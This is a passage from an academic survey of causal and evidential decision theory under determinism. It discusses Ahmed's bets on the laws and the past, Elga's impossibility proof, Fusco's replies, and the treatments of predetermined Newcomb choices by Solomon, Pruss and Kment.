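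With these worlds, you would speak truly by affirming L if and only if L is true, and by denying it if and only if L is false. CDT then assigns a value of 0.99 to affirming L and 0.01 to denying it. CDT also recommends affirming H, which Dorr's account doesn't.

The drawback is that the consequences of an action can contradict one another. If you denied L, the past would be the same, L would be true, and you would deny L, but that past and L together entail that you affirm L. Schwarz had already considered a similar repair and worried about how to value such an outcome. Williamson and Sandgren answer that we can value an impossible world by the outcome that holds in it, here that you speak falsely. This works when the agent cares about one thing that the contradiction does not affect. It is less clear what to do if she also cares whether her choice fits the laws.

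Holding the laws fixed also creates a need for selective CDT. Suppose a physicist tells you that the truth of L determines that you will *not* affirm L. This need not change your credence in L, so a theory that holds L fixed still recommends affirming it. But you know that if you affirm L, L is false, and Williamson and Sandgren agree that you should deny it. Selective CDT gives that result by excluding the outcome in which you truly affirm L, since it would violate the laws. The bet on P needs the same treatment. The theory therefore uses impossible worlds to hold the laws fixed, but excludes some of them when an agent knows enough about what the laws determine.

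### Betting on the laws of this world

Williamson and Sandgren also have a proposal for people who dislike impossible worlds. When scientists debate whether L is true, they are debating the laws of this world, not those of whatever world they would be in if they acted differently. So we could take your decision to be about whether *the actual world* obeys L, where "the actual world" is a rigid designator, meaning it picks out the same world whichever possibility we are considering.

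Suppose L is true and you affirm it. If you had denied it, the past would have been the same and something would have violated L. But it would still have been true that this world, the one we are in, obeys L. So your denial would have been wrong. Once again, affirming has a utility of 0.99.

This proposal needs only possible worlds, but it has other problems. If our world obeys L, then it is true in every possible world that our world obeys L, so the claim is necessary if true. An account of credence that gives every necessary truth a credence of 1 therefore cannot represent a scientist who is unsure whether our world obeys L. The proposal also has a strange consequence for what would have happened if you had denied L. You would have said that L does not actually hold, and it would not have held in the world you were in, but you would have lost because the bet is about our world.

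An opponent can also insist that your payoff depends on L itself and not on whether this world obeys it. Williamson and Sandgren reply that such a bet may not be a genuine decision. They require that if a dependency hypothesis is true, it would still be true whatever the agent did. As they put it, "you can't make a difference to how you can make a difference." The bet on L itself fails this requirement. Suppose L is true and you affirm it. On Lewis's rule, you would speak truly whether you affirmed or denied L, because L would have been false if you had denied it. But if you had denied L, you might then have spoken falsely by affirming it, so the hypothesis that you would speak truly either way might not have been true.

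If possible worlds are the only worlds available, CDT gives no recommendation about a bet on L itself. Williamson and Sandgren think this is acceptable because we confuse that bet with one on the laws of this world, where affirming is plainly right. This is plausible for a scientist who wants to describe the world she lives in. But the original agent only wanted to speak truly, and on Lewis's rule, if she had denied L, her denial would have been true. It is odd that a theory of choice gives her no recommendation.

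Rigid designators also create a new problem for CDT. Suppose someone offers you a bet that costs you $10 if you actually take it and pays you $100 if you actually don't. Declining leaves you with nothing either way. If your credence that you will take the bet is 0.1, CDT values taking it at 0.1 × (−10) + 0.9 × 100 = $89, even though anyone who takes it loses $10. Selective CDT can again set the $100 aside, as Williamson and Sandgren do.

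### Holding fixed what the choice does not influence

Another way to keep both the past and the laws starts from causes instead of ranking whole worlds. Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, introduces it with the football coach Pete Carroll, whose team lost a Super Bowl after he called a pass play at the end. To make better choices in future, Carroll should ask what would have happened if he had called a running play in the same situation, not what would have had to happen earlier in the game for him to call one.

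To answer the useful question, we imagine an intervention on his choice. An intervention gives something a new value from outside, bypassing its usual causes. We represent the situation by variables, such as which play Carroll calls and who wins, and equations that specify how each variable depends on its causes. Then we cut the link between the choice and its causes, set the choice to its new value, and use the other equations to work out what follows. Everything the choice does not influence stays the same.

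Gallow applies this idea to a pair of bets adapted from Ahmed's. In the first, you are certain that the laws are deterministic and that nothing ever violates them:

| | Nothing violates the laws | Something violates the laws |
|---|---|---|
| Bet a | $10 | $0 |
| Bet b | $1 | $11 |

Bet a looks obviously right. But on Lewis's rule, if you take a, you get $10 and would have got $11 from b. If you take b, you get $1 and would have got nothing from a. Either way, b is worth a dollar more, so CDT recommends it. In the second bet, the payoffs depend on whether the initial state of the universe was c, and you are certain that it was. Dorr's account makes b a dollar better here for the same reason.

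On Gallow's account, your choice does not influence whether anything violates the laws. So if you took b, nothing would violate them, and you would get $1. Your choice does not influence the initial state either, so b would also get you $1 in the second case. CDT recommends a in both cases. The same reasoning favors affirming L, because what you say does not influence whether L is true.

This may look like a stipulation, and Gallow points out that anyone can write down equations that give the desired answer. So he sets conditions that a causal model must meet to be correct. The equations must stay true when we vary the causes in small ways, and the model must not leave out any influence among its variables. The variables must also be distinct, which requires at least that every combination of their values is possible. Gallow needs distinctness for ordinary cases too. Suppose a die lands on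 five, which is both high and odd. Landing high and landing odd are not separate causes that we could change one at a time. If we treated them that way, we would have to accept one of two claims, neither of which seems true: that the die would still have landed odd if it had not landed high, or that it would still have landed high if it had not landed odd.

The condition also explains how Gallow avoids the contradiction among the four claims. One correct model includes your choice and whether anything violates the laws, and another includes your choice and the initial state. No correct model includes all three, because the actual initial state and unbroken laws leave only one choice possible. So the theory implies that if you had chosen differently, the laws would have held, and that the initial state would have been the same, but not that both would have been true together. Gallow gives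 up the claim that if several things would have been true, whatever they jointly necessitate would also have been true.

One drawback is that CDT gives no recommendation about a third bet, in which a pays $10 if the initial state was c *and* nothing violates the laws, and $0 otherwise, while b pays $1 or $11. Gallow denies that this is a counterexample, because he thinks it is unclear whether the combined fact is outside your control, even if each part is. Suppose you do not toss a coin but could have. Nothing you could have done would have made it land heads, and nothing would have made it land tails. But you do control whether it lands neither way, because you could have tossed it. So two facts can each be outside your control while their combination is not.

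The example shows that facts outside your control can combine into one that you do control, but Gallow says he is unsure whether the past and the laws combine in this way. Ahmed's bet on P may also cause difficulty, because if a causal model holds P fixed when you consider raising your arm, raising it is still worth $9 more. Gallow's two bets are easier because the agent is already certain of the fact she bets on.

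### Letting the question settle which worlds count

McNamara thinks CDT went wrong by using the same rule of closeness in every decision. He borrows an old example: it can seem right to say that if Julius Caesar had fought in the Korean War, he would have used nuclear weapons, but it can also seem right to say that he would have used catapults. What we hold fixed depends on whether the conversation is about modern weapons or Caesar's own. The example of Fred on the rooftop showed that context can decide whether the past stays fixed. McNamara argues that context also matters when nobody is reasoning back to how the choice might have come about.

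In his theory, the context makes a question salient, and the closest world where you act differently must have the same answer to that question as the actual world. Your action must not causally influence the answer, and every answer must be compatible with every option. In Newcomb's problem, the question is how much money the opaque box contains. The amount is the same in the closest worlds, so you should two-box. When you must affirm or deny L, the question is whether L is true. The utility of affirming L is then your credence that L is true, and the utility of denying it is your credence that L is false.

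The bet on the past is harder. McNamara's version uses a specific proposition H about the distant past, which would determine with L that you keep your arm down. If H is false, L determines that you raise it. You are almost certain of L. The payoffs for H are those that P had before, and one way to set out the decision is to ask only whether H is true. But you can also set it out like this:

| | L is true | L is false and H is true | L is false and H is false |
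|---|---|---|---|
| Raise your arm | −$1 | $10 | −$1 |
| Keep it down | $1 | $1 | −$10 |

Raising your arm is better in every state in the first table, but not in this one. McNamara thinks both questions are salient. He can't hold fixed the answers to both, because some combinations, such as H and L both being true, are incompatible with raising your arm. So he holds fixed only what the two questions have in common, which is nothing. Any world you regard as possible can then count as closest.

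To turn this into a utility, he gives credences to the possible orderings of worlds as if you were drawing worlds from an urn one at a time, with your credences as the odds. The first world drawn is the actual one, and the closest world where you raise your arm is the first one drawn where you do. The probability that you lose $1 in that world is your credence that you lose $1 given that you raise your arm. CDT's formula therefore gives the same figures as EDT's, about −1 for raising your arm and about 1 for keeping it down. McNamara's theory gives the same advice as EDT about his bet on the conjunction of the past and the laws, because only the trivial question is compatible with both options in that case.

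This theory gets more of the cases right than its rivals, but its verdicts depend heavily on which question is asked. In Newcomb's problem, one could ask whether the oracle is right, and holding that answer fixed would favor one-boxing. McNamara replies that asking this question involves reading the counterfactuals as reasoning back from your choice to the prediction. He adds, following Joyce, that you can make the prediction wrong, so its accuracy is not independent of what you do. This is a good reason to exclude the question, but it is harder to see why two salient questions about the past and the laws should cancel each other out. Someone who noticed only the question about H would have to raise her arm, even though her payoffs and evidence would be the same as those of someone who noticed both.

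### No fact about what to do

Schwarz is tempted by the view that there is no fact about what you should do in either of Ahmed's cases. He prefers to state CDT in terms of supposing an action, and he suggests that such suppositions may be undefined when the payoffs depend on exactly what the laws or the distant past are. We may have no settled way of supposing that you deny L when what matters to you is whether L would still be true, even though we know how to suppose that someone takes an umbrella.

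A case from *Decision-making under determinism* gives some support to this view. Suppose you have strong evidence for L, and also for a proposition about the early universe that, together with L, entails that you lower your arm. You affirm the conjunction of the two by lowering your arm and deny it by raising your arm. In that earlier discussion, Schwarz thought you should affirm the conjunction because your evidence is so strong. But if you raise your arm, the conjunction must be false, so your denial is guaranteed to be true. If you lower your arm, there is some chance that you are wrong. EDT therefore recommends denying the conjunction, as does any theory that evaluates an option by considering only possible worlds in which you take it. Even a theory that handles Ahmed's cases well can recommend denying something for which you have excellent evidence.

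Each answer here has a good argument against it, so it is tempting to let decision theory make no recommendation. That is much less tempting in the simple case, where Schwarz himself says that affirming L is surely right. A theory that makes no recommendation cannot explain why. Kment agrees that affirming L is right in some versions of the simple case, but not in all. The physicist friend's news about what L determines shows that a small addition can reverse the answer, and a decision theory ought to be able to distinguish such versions.

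### Is the relation still an objective one?

Apart from Dorr, who also appeals to how people speak, the philosophers in this dispute largely choose among accounts of "what would happen" by looking at the advice that follows from each. The relation can still be objective. A surveyor may measure heights from sea level for convenience, but he doesn't decide how high a hill is above the sea. Similarly, once we have decided to hold fixed everything your choice does not influence, whether you would speak truly by affirming L is a matter of fact.

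A more serious worry is that the explanation may be circular. CDT was supposed to tell you to affirm L *because* you would then speak truly. If we count a world as closest only because that makes affirming L the best choice, we are using the advice to justify the counterfactual, so we cannot also use the counterfactual to justify the advice. Gallow is in the best position to answer. His rule follows from a general idea about causal influence, and it also explains why, when a coin has landed heads, someone who turned down a bet on heads would have won if she had taken it. Still, he cannot say which choice is objectively best in the combined bet on the initial state and the laws, even for an onlooker who knows all the relevant facts.

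McNamara's relation also depends on which worlds the agent regards as possible. He uses only those worlds, so CDT never requires her to consider worlds she has ruled out. This answers Kment's objection that dwelling on such worlds is wishful thinking. But it also means that the closest world can differ for two people who face the same bet, in the same world and with the same question in mind, because they have ruled out different things. What would happen if they acted otherwise then depends partly on what they believe.

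## One theory of the laws, two decisions: Elga's proof

Ahmed's arguments work against one version of CDT at a time, so a causal decision theorist could hope for a new way of supposing an action that handles both the laws and the past. In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Elga (2021) proves that no theory in a very wide class has one. His proof uses two decisions that an agent could face with the same beliefs. Causal decision theorists are drawn to a particular answer in each, and no theory in the class gives both answers.

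### The two decisions

Let D be the proposition that certain deterministic regularities are exceptionless laws of nature. Your evidence favors D, so your credence in it is above 1/2. You can raise your hand or not. You are sure that neither option would causally affect the distant past or the truth of D.

In the decision Elga calls Betting on the laws, you endorse D by raising your hand and deny it by not doing so. You care only about endorsing truths and denying falsehoods:

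| | D is true | D is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your hand | 1 | 0 |
| Do not raise it | 0 | 1 |

This is Ahmed's simple bet on a deterministic law, and Elga thinks you should obviously raise your hand.

In Newcomb on the past, your options and credences are the same but you care about other things. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, together with D, entails that you raise your hand now. You would greatly like H to be true, which is worth M to you. You would slightly prefer not to raise your hand, which is worth T:

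| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your hand | M | 0 |
| Do not raise it | M + T | T |

If M is 1,000,000 and T is 1,000, these are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with H being true in place of the million being in the box, and raising your hand in place of one-boxing. The dominance argument for two-boxing carries over. H is about 1900, which you cannot influence, and you get T more by keeping your hand down whether or not H is true. So anyone who two-boxes because of that argument has the same reason to keep her hand down.

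### Suppositional theories

Elga calls a decision theory suppositional if it uses the formula that EDT and CDT share, which weights outcomes by your credences on the supposition that you take the option. He requires only that these suppositional credences obey the laws of probability, that they give the option itself a credence of 1, and that the theory derive them from your actual credences by the same rule in every decision.

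EDT, Gibbard and Harper's version of CDT, and the versions of CDT that average over dependency hypotheses are all suppositional. Replacing Lewis's counterfactuals with Dorr's, or dividing up the dependency hypotheses differently, produces another suppositional theory. The definition doesn't specify the rule, so the proof also covers suppositional theories that nobody has thought of yet.

### The proof

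H and D can each be true or false, which makes four combinations. Whatever the theory, we can write its supposed credences in them as follows:

| | H and D | H but not D | D but not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing you raise your hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| Supposing you do not | 0 | d | e | f |

Each row adds up to 1, and none of the numbers is negative. The proof uses determinism only to get the two zeros. If D is true, the state of the world in 1900 determines whether you raise your hand. You raise it if H is true and keep it down if H is false. So no possible world combines D and H with a lowered hand, or D and not-H with a raised one, and a suppositional theory has to give these combinations zero credence.

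In Betting on the laws, raising your hand is worth your supposed credence that D is true, which is a. Not raising it is worth your supposed credence that D is false, which is d + f. A theory that recommends raising your hand therefore needs

a > d + f

In Newcomb on the past, raising your hand is worth M(a + b) and not raising it is worth Md + T. A theory that recommends not raising it needs M(a + b) < Md + T, or equivalently

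a + b − d < T/M

The dominance argument applies however small T is compared with M, so the theory must satisfy this inequality for all positive values of T and M. If a + b − d were even slightly above zero, a small enough T would violate it. So

a + b ≤ d

It follows that a ≤ d, and therefore that a ≤ d + f, which contradicts the requirement from Betting on the laws.

The algebra reflects a conflict between two-boxing and preferring to endorse D. A two-boxer must think H at least as likely supposing she keeps her hand down as supposing she raises it. But if her hand stays down and H is true, D must be false. So if she thinks H likely supposing she keeps her hand down, she must also think it likely that D would be false in that case, and then denying D looks at least as good as endorsing it.

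The step that lets T shrink is necessary. If the proof covered only M = 1,000,000 and T = 1,000, a theory could give both answers with a = 0.5005, c = 0.4995, d = e = 0.5 and b = f = 0. Endorsing D would be worth 0.5005 and denying it 0.5. In Newcomb on the past, raising your hand would be worth 500,500 and not raising it 501,000. But this theory would switch to one-boxing if T fell below 500, so its advice does not come from dominance reasoning.

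### One set of credences

Suppose your credence in D is 0.9 and you think you are equally likely to raise your hand or keep it down. If D is false, H has probability 0.5 and is independent of what you do.

Lewis's rule holds the past fixed, so your credence in H is 0.5 on either supposition. If you suppose that you raise your hand, your credence is 0.45 that H and D are both true, 0.05 that only H is true, and 0.5 that both are false, since raising your hand when H is false would require D to be false. If you suppose that you keep it down, your credence is 0.5 that only H is true, 0.45 that only D is true, and 0.05 that both are false.

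EDT keeps your credence in D at 0.9 instead. On either supposition, the other 0.1 is divided equally between H without D and neither. Dorr's account gives the same figures, because it holds the laws fixed and lets the past vary. With M = 1,000,000 and T = 1,000, the values are

| | Endorse D | Deny D | Raise hand, Newcomb on the past | Keep it down, Newcomb on the past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past held fixed | 0.45 | 0.55 | 500,000 | 501,000 |
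| Laws held fixed | 0.90 | 0.10 | 950,000 | 51,000 |

So holding the past fixed gives the causal theorist's answer in Newcomb on the past but the wrong answer in Betting on the laws, and holding the laws fixed does the reverse.

A theory that held both fixed would assign credence 0.9 to D and 0.5 to H on either supposition. But if you suppose that you raise your hand, D is true only where H is true, so D cannot be more likely than H. If you suppose that you keep it down, D is true only where H is false, so D cannot be more likely than not-H. Elga proves that no suppositional theory can hold both fixed if your credence in D is above 1/2.

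If H were about the prediction of a fallible oracle, the conflict would disappear. You could give credences of 0.45, 0.05, 0.45 and 0.05 to the four combinations on either supposition, endorse D, and keep your hand down in Newcomb on the past. The conflict comes from the entailment, which even a very accurate oracle would not produce. Williamson and Sandgren avoid the proof by using impossible worlds to put some credence where Elga has zeros, which takes their proposal outside his definition.

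### Which premise to give up

Elga does not choose among the possible responses, and as a causal decision theorist he wishes he did not have to. One could deny that you should endorse D. If laws of nature are only summaries of what happens, perhaps your choice does have some causal influence on them. Another response is to one-box in Newcomb on the past, as EDT and Dorr's counterfactuals recommend, and attribute any discomfort to the agent's eccentric interest in the state of the world in 1900. Selective CDT and Kment's rule also reject dominance reasoning in this case.

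The remaining possibility is a non-suppositional theory. Ralph Wedgwood's benchmark theory, which scores each option in each state against a standard for that state, gives both of the answers Elga wants but faces a counterexample of its own. Elga also suggests that an agent might hold different things fixed in different decisions, the laws in Betting on the laws and the past in Newcomb on the past. He adds that it isn't obvious how to extend this to choices that combine the two.

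McNamara develops a theory of this kind but does not use it to defend both answers. He denies that a bet on the determining past is relevantly like Newcomb's problem, and his theory gives the same answer as EDT about the bet.

### Fusco's reply

Fusco (2024), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, defends CDT by rejecting the assumption that a causal decision theorist must apply supposition to the same prior credences in both decisions. She accepts both of Elga's answers and the two zeros.

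Elga starts by treating laws as predictors. You are sure that some theory of the laws is true, and D is the leading candidate. Given the state of the world in 1900, D predicts whether you will raise your hand, and H is the proposition that D predicts you will. You are fairly confident that D is true, but you have no idea what it predicts, because you don't know the exact state of the world in 1900. What you do is excellent evidence of what D predicts, so as you become more confident that you will raise your hand, you become more confident that D predicts you will.

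Under CDT, changes like this can alter the values of your options, which philosophers call decision dependence. In an example from Gibbard and Harper, you must go to Damascus or Aleppo, and Death is waiting in the city named in an appointment book he filled in weeks ago. You are almost certain that the book names whichever city you will go to. Surviving is worth 10 and dying 0. If your credence that the book names Damascus is 0.6, going there is worth 4 and going to Aleppo is worth 6. But once you set off for Aleppo, you begin to think the book names Aleppo, and Damascus looks better.

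Other choices look better as you become more confident that you will make them. In Fusco's example, you can stay in Hoboken or take a free bus to Secaucus. A very good predictor left $10 in Hoboken if she predicted you would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she predicted you would go. If your credence that you will stay is 0.75, staying is worth $7.50 and going is worth $3.75. If you were sure you would go, going would be worth $15 and staying would be worth nothing.

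Skyrms devised a theory of how deliberation should proceed in such cases. The agent shifts some credence towards options that currently look better than her average prospect, updates her other credences to match, and recalculates. Starting from 0.75, she ends up certain that she will stay. Fusco prefers a more permissive theory, which lets the agent settle on any option that is no worse than the others once she is nearly certain she will choose it. Under this theory, she could take the bus.

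According to Fusco, your credences in Betting on the laws can move towards raising your hand, and so towards H. In Newcomb on the past, they move towards keeping it down, and so away from H. You start with the same credences in both decisions but act on different ones. Fusco grants that Elga has shown that no single set of credences supports both choices, but she denies that this rules out a single starting point that can lead to both.

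The distinction is a good one, but Elga's proof still applies to CDT. Fusco also holds that keeping your hand down is better in Newcomb on the past whatever your credences about your own acts. These must include your credences at the end of deliberation about Betting on the laws. If those credences support keeping your hand down in Newcomb on the past for all values of M and T, Elga's proof implies that they do not make endorsing D better than denying it. If someone holds the past fixed and becomes 99% sure that she will raise her hand, then with the figures above she values endorsing D at 0.891 and denying it at 0.991. Both values have risen, but denying D is still better by 0.1.

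The difficulty is hard to see in the New Jersey example. Fusco pairs it with a Newcomb problem about the same trip. In that problem, a second predictor put $20 in your bank account if she predicted you would stay, and you get $5 for going to Secaucus. If your credence that you will stay is 0.75, staying is better in the first problem, by $7.50 to $3.75, and going is better in the second, by $20 to $15. The same credences support both choices, so these problems do not have the structure of Elga's.

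The same difficulty appears when Fusco considers someone who faces both of Elga's decisions at once. Suppose keeping your hand down gets you $1,000 and a correct bet on D gets you $2,000. Fusco thinks you can raise your hand and end up certain that you did better than you otherwise would have, because you get $2,000 instead of $1,000 and the large prize that depends on H is unaffected. But this compares raising your hand with keeping it down while H and D are both true, which is one of the combinations that get zero in the proof. If you had kept your hand down and H had still been true, D would have been false, and you would have won both the $1,000 and the $2,000.

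To give both of Elga's answers, then, a causal decision theorist has to change what she holds fixed from one decision to the other; changing her credences is not enough. Fusco declines to say whether the past or the laws would have been different if you had acted otherwise. Her advice about the bus does not depend on the answer, because the payoffs there depend only on a prediction. In Betting on the laws, the payoff depends on whether D itself is true, so the advice does depend on the answer.

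### The collapse lemma

If agents learn from their own choices, perhaps they should evaluate each option using the credences they would have after choosing it. The philosopher Andy Egan argued for this with the case of Mary, who is deciding whether to shoot a dictator and wants to shoot only if she will hit him. A brain lesion makes people murderous and also spoils their aim. Mary doubts she has it, so she now thinks she would hit if she shot. But shooting would be strong evidence that she has the lesion. Egan thinks she should use her credence that she would hit if she shot, *given* that she shoots. That credence is low, so she should not shoot. He also thinks CDT is right about Newcomb's problem, so he wants a theory between CDT and EDT.

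Fusco (2025), in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, uses a result from Gibbard and Harper's original paper to argue that this middle ground is not there. The result has four assumptions:

- The agent's credences obey the laws of probability.
- If she does A, and S would be true if she did A, then S is true.
- Either S would be true if she did A, or S would be false if she did A.
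- When she learns exactly that she does A, her new credences are her old ones conditional on A.

Suppose she does A. If the counterfactual A □→ S is true, then S is true, by the second assumption. If the counterfactual is false, then S would be false if she did A, by the third assumption, so S is false. The propositions "A and A □→ S" and "A and S" are therefore true in exactly the same worlds, and

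Cr(A □→ S | A) = Cr(A ∧ (A □→ S)) / Cr(A) = Cr(A ∧ S) / Cr(A) = Cr(S | A)

By the fourth assumption, the left-hand side is her credence in the counterfactual after she learns that she does A. The right-hand side is the credence that EDT uses.

The third assumption is controversial because it requires a fact about how an untossed coin would have landed. But Fusco points out that the derivation needs only the weaker principle that if the agent does A, the closest world in which she does A is the actual one. Fusco also proves a version for Lewis's counterfactuals about chances. This version requires the agent's credences to match the chances she expects.

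So Egan's formula gives the same values as EDT's and favors one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. Egan therefore cannot use it to recommend two-boxing and also tell Mary not to shoot.

The lemma does not make CDT equivalent to EDT, because it concerns only counterfactuals about the act the agent performs. A player who has just one-boxed is 99% confident that the million is in the opaque box. She is also 99% confident that she would have got $1,001,000 by two-boxing, whereas EDT uses her credence in that outcome given two-boxing, which is 0.01.

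The same is true in Betting on the laws when the past is held fixed. As you become certain that you will endorse D, CDT's value for endorsing it approaches 0.9, which is also EDT's value. CDT's value for denying it approaches 1, whereas EDT's is 0.1. On McNamara's theory, CDT and EDT agree about every option, even before the agent acts, when the context holds nothing fixed.

Fusco answers Egan by rejecting the fourth assumption for counterfactuals about chances. She compares them to claims about what might be so. Someone who has ruled out rain and then learns that it might be raining should end up with some credence in rain, but none of her conditional credences could supply it. Similarly, Fusco suggests, if you are sure that the chance of S would be x if you did A, then once you do A your credence in S should be x, whatever your earlier conditional credence was. This would block Egan's argument,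 though she offers it only as a start. It would also mean that such counterfactuals are no longer ordinary propositions, true in some worlds and false in others, which is a problem for Lewis's version of CDT because it requires the agent to have credences in them. Elga's proof would be unaffected, because it does not depend on any assumption about how an agent learns from what she does.

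## Newcomb's problem with a predetermined choice

The usual version of Newcomb's problem does not specify whether the past and the laws of nature determine the player's choice. Two-boxers tend to think this doesn't matter, because she cannot influence the contents of the opaque box either way. But a player who suspects that her choice is determined may be unable to apply CDT at all. Kment's rule removes this difficulty, but it makes the right choice depend on how likely she thinks it is that her choice is determined.

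### Combinations without a value

Consider a player who is certain that the past and the laws determine her choice but doesn't know which choice they determine. She thinks the two are equally likely, and she is 99% confident in the oracle's prediction, as before. Her decision has four states:

| State | Credence | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past and laws determine one-boxing; million in the box | 0.495 | $1,000,000 | impossible |
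| Past and laws determine one-boxing; box empty | 0.005 | $0 | impossible |
| Past and laws determine two-boxing; million in the box | 0.005 | impossible | $1,001,000 |
| Past and laws determine two-boxing; box empty | 0.495 | impossible | $1,000 |

Solomon (2018), in *Decision*, a conference talk about Ahmed's bet on the past, argues that CDT is silent about decisions with gaps like these. Applied to this table, the argument has four steps:

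1. The player has no influence over what the past and the laws determine, so CDT must give each state the same weight whichever option she is assessing.
2. When she assesses two-boxing, the state in the first row therefore has a weight of 0.495.
3. No possible world combines that state with two-boxing, so the combination has no value.
4. A weighted sum is undefined if one of its terms has a positive weight and no value. Two-boxing therefore has no expected utility, and neither does one-boxing, because of the last two rows.

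The argument applies if the player has any credence above zero that her choice is predetermined, because that credence puts an undefined term into the sum. She doesn't need to believe that the whole universe is deterministic, since the argument is only about this one choice.

In the talk, Solomon limits the problem to decisions where something the agent cares about depends on whether her choice is predetermined. An ordinary Newcomb player could then avoid the problem by using only two states, "million" and "no million". But this doesn't help if an option's utility should be the same however finely she divides the states, because the four-state description of her decision is just as accurate.

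She might reply that a state should never include information about what she is going to do. Solomon answers that this restriction is harmless but unnecessary when nothing determines the choice. Two-boxing would then cause her not to be in a state where she one-boxes, so CDT already gives no weight to the impossible combination of two-boxing in such a state. But if the past determines the choice, two-boxing cannot cause the past to have been different, so CDT still gives the combination weight.

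Pruss (2010) had already raised a similar difficulty in *Causal decision theory and determinism*. He imagines someone who knows everything causally upstream of your choice. If determinism is true, this person knows what you will choose, so it makes no sense to ask which choice would be better news to them. Pruss concludes that anyone who deliberates in a deterministic world is trying to estimate two values, one of which is undefined, and that someone who is sure of determinism cannot deliberate consistently.

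### Three ways out

A causal decision theorist could tell the player to assume that nothing has determined her choice, whatever her evidence suggests. This removes every state with a gap. Solomon prefers this solution in the talk and connects it with the old idea that people must act as if they were free. He argues for it by treating how to represent a decision as a further decision. If nothing determines the player's choice, excluding the states in which something does will make her probabilities more accurate. If something determines it regardless of how she deliberates, it doesn't matter whether she excludes them.

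The remaining possibility is that the past determines her choice by way of her deliberation. The past would then also determine how she decides to represent the choice, so the same question arises about that decision, and so on. Solomon thinks the only way to stop this regress is to assume that none of these decisions is determined in this way. But a player who doubts that she may assume this about her choice between the boxes has no better reason to assume it about the further decisions. In Kment's bet on determinism, the assumption would also lead someone who is 99% sure of determinism to give up a nearly certain million dollars for a small chance of one dollar.

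The theorist could instead redistribute all the weight of the impossible combinations among the possible ones. The drawback is that the player's credences about the past may then differ between the two options, even though neither option affects the past. Two-boxers object to such differences in EDT, and a theorist who allows them may have to recommend one-boxing to a player who is confident enough that her choice is predetermined. Selective CDT also gives some impossible combinations no weight, and Solomon has raised several worries about whether it recommends two-boxing in every case.

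Finally, the theorist could fill the gaps by asking what would happen if the player two-boxed although she was determined to one-box. On Lewis's rule, the first gap under two-boxing becomes $1,001,000, and the utilities are again 500,000 for one-boxing and 501,000 for two-boxing. But a world where this happens must contain a violation of law, a different past or different laws. The player is certain the actual world isn't like that, and Solomon asks why she should care what happens there. This method also leads CDT to recommend raising your arm in Ahmed's bet on the past.

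### Kment's principle of Fixity

Kment redistributes the weight according to a principle he calls Fixity: if an agent is certain that P is an unaffected fact, she remains certain of P when she supposes any of her options. It follows that if P and an option together leave only one possible outcome, the option's utility is the value of that outcome.

This settles one version of Newcomb's problem. Suppose the player is certain that facts her decision doesn't affect, including the laws and facts about the past, guarantee that the oracle is right. She must keep assuming this when she supposes either option. One-boxing is then worth 1,000,000 and two-boxing 1,000, so she should one-box. Kment notes that some philosophers have been tempted to one-box when the oracle is certain to be right, even if they two-box otherwise.

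Fixity requires a careful definition of an unaffected fact. As the first section explained, under determinism the laws plus yesterday's complete state are true in exactly the same possible worlds as the laws plus tomorrow's complete state. If we identified a fact with the set of worlds where it holds, these two conjunctions would be the same fact, which we would have to classify as affected or unaffected. If it were unaffected, the player would have to hold tomorrow fixed, including everything her decision brings about, and deciding would be pointless. If it were affected, she could hold yesterday's state and the laws fixed separately, but not together.

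Kment therefore uses a notion that can distinguish propositions that are true in the same worlds but differ in what they are about. Philosophers call such a notion hyperintensional. Kment also adopts the principle that, unless causes can come after their effects, any proposition solely about the time before the decision, the laws, or both is unaffected by the decision. This principle covers the proposition that combines the laws with yesterday's state, but not the one that combines the laws with tomorrow's state.

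He also takes causation broadly, to include other kinds of explanation. For example, someone deciding whether to raise both arms should not hold fixed whether she raises her left arm, because raising both arms includes raising the left one, even though it doesn't cause her to raise it.

These distinctions complicate the theory, but if determinism is true, any theory that lets the future vary while holding the whole past and the laws fixed needs something similar. A rule stated only in terms of possible worlds cannot let the future vary in this way, because only one future is possible given the past and the laws.

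### The real value of an option

The standard player is not certain whether the opaque box contains the million, so Fixity alone does not settle what she should do. Kment adds that she should defer to a version of herself who is perfectly rational, has the same options and values, and knows every unaffected fact. The player does not know what utilities this counterpart would assign, but can estimate them.

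An option is *open* if it and all the unaffected facts are jointly possible. The *real value* of an open option is the value of the outcome in the possible worlds where the agent takes it and all the unaffected facts hold. For instance, if the box contains the million and both options are open, the real value of two-boxing is 1,001,000. Kment assumes throughout that an option and the unaffected facts together leave only one outcome possible. This holds in Newcomb's problem, where the contents of the box and the player's choice determine what she gets.

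Suppose the player is certain that both options are open. Let b stand for a complete hypothesis about the unaffected facts, and let O_Ab be the outcome if b is true and she does A. Her estimate of the real value of A is then

U(A) = Σ_b Cr(b) · V(O_Ab)

This resembles Skyrms's version of CDT, except that b includes all the unaffected facts and not just the causally relevant ones.

If an option isn't open, it has no real value, and the formula breaks down, as Solomon's argument would lead one to expect. Kment sees two natural ways to extend it. One is to replace the missing real value with the nearest substitute, the value of the outcome in the worlds that come closest to matching all the unaffected facts. On his account of closeness, this is the value of what would happen if the agent took the option, so the result is the counterfactual version of CDT. The other is to keep real value and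 estimate it on the assumption that it exists:

U(A) = Σ_b Cr(b | A is open) · V(O_Ab)

where the sum now runs only over hypotheses that leave A open.

Kment chooses the second formula. The substitute value would make sense if the counterpart used it, but she assigns the excluded option no utility. She knows which unaffected facts exclude it, and to assign it a utility she would have to imagine that some of those facts were false, which violates Fixity. This also answers Pruss, because the player can still estimate each of the two values on the assumption that it is defined, even though one of them may well be undefined.

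To suppose two-boxing, CDT moves the 0.495 in the first row of the four-state table to worlds where the player two-boxes and finds the million, although no such world is consistent with what she is certain of. Kment's rule discards the first two rows, because two-boxing is not open in them. It then scales up the other two, so her credence in finding the million is 0.005 / 0.5 = 0.01. If an option is open in a world but the agent doesn't take it there, the rule moves that world's credence only to worlds that share every fact her choice doesn't affect.

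According to Kment, the player should assume that an option is open when she estimates its objective value, because an option has no objective value unless it is open. He does not base this on the claim that she must think of herself as free to take the option, and he takes no position on whether people are free in a deterministic world.

### A weighted average of two theories

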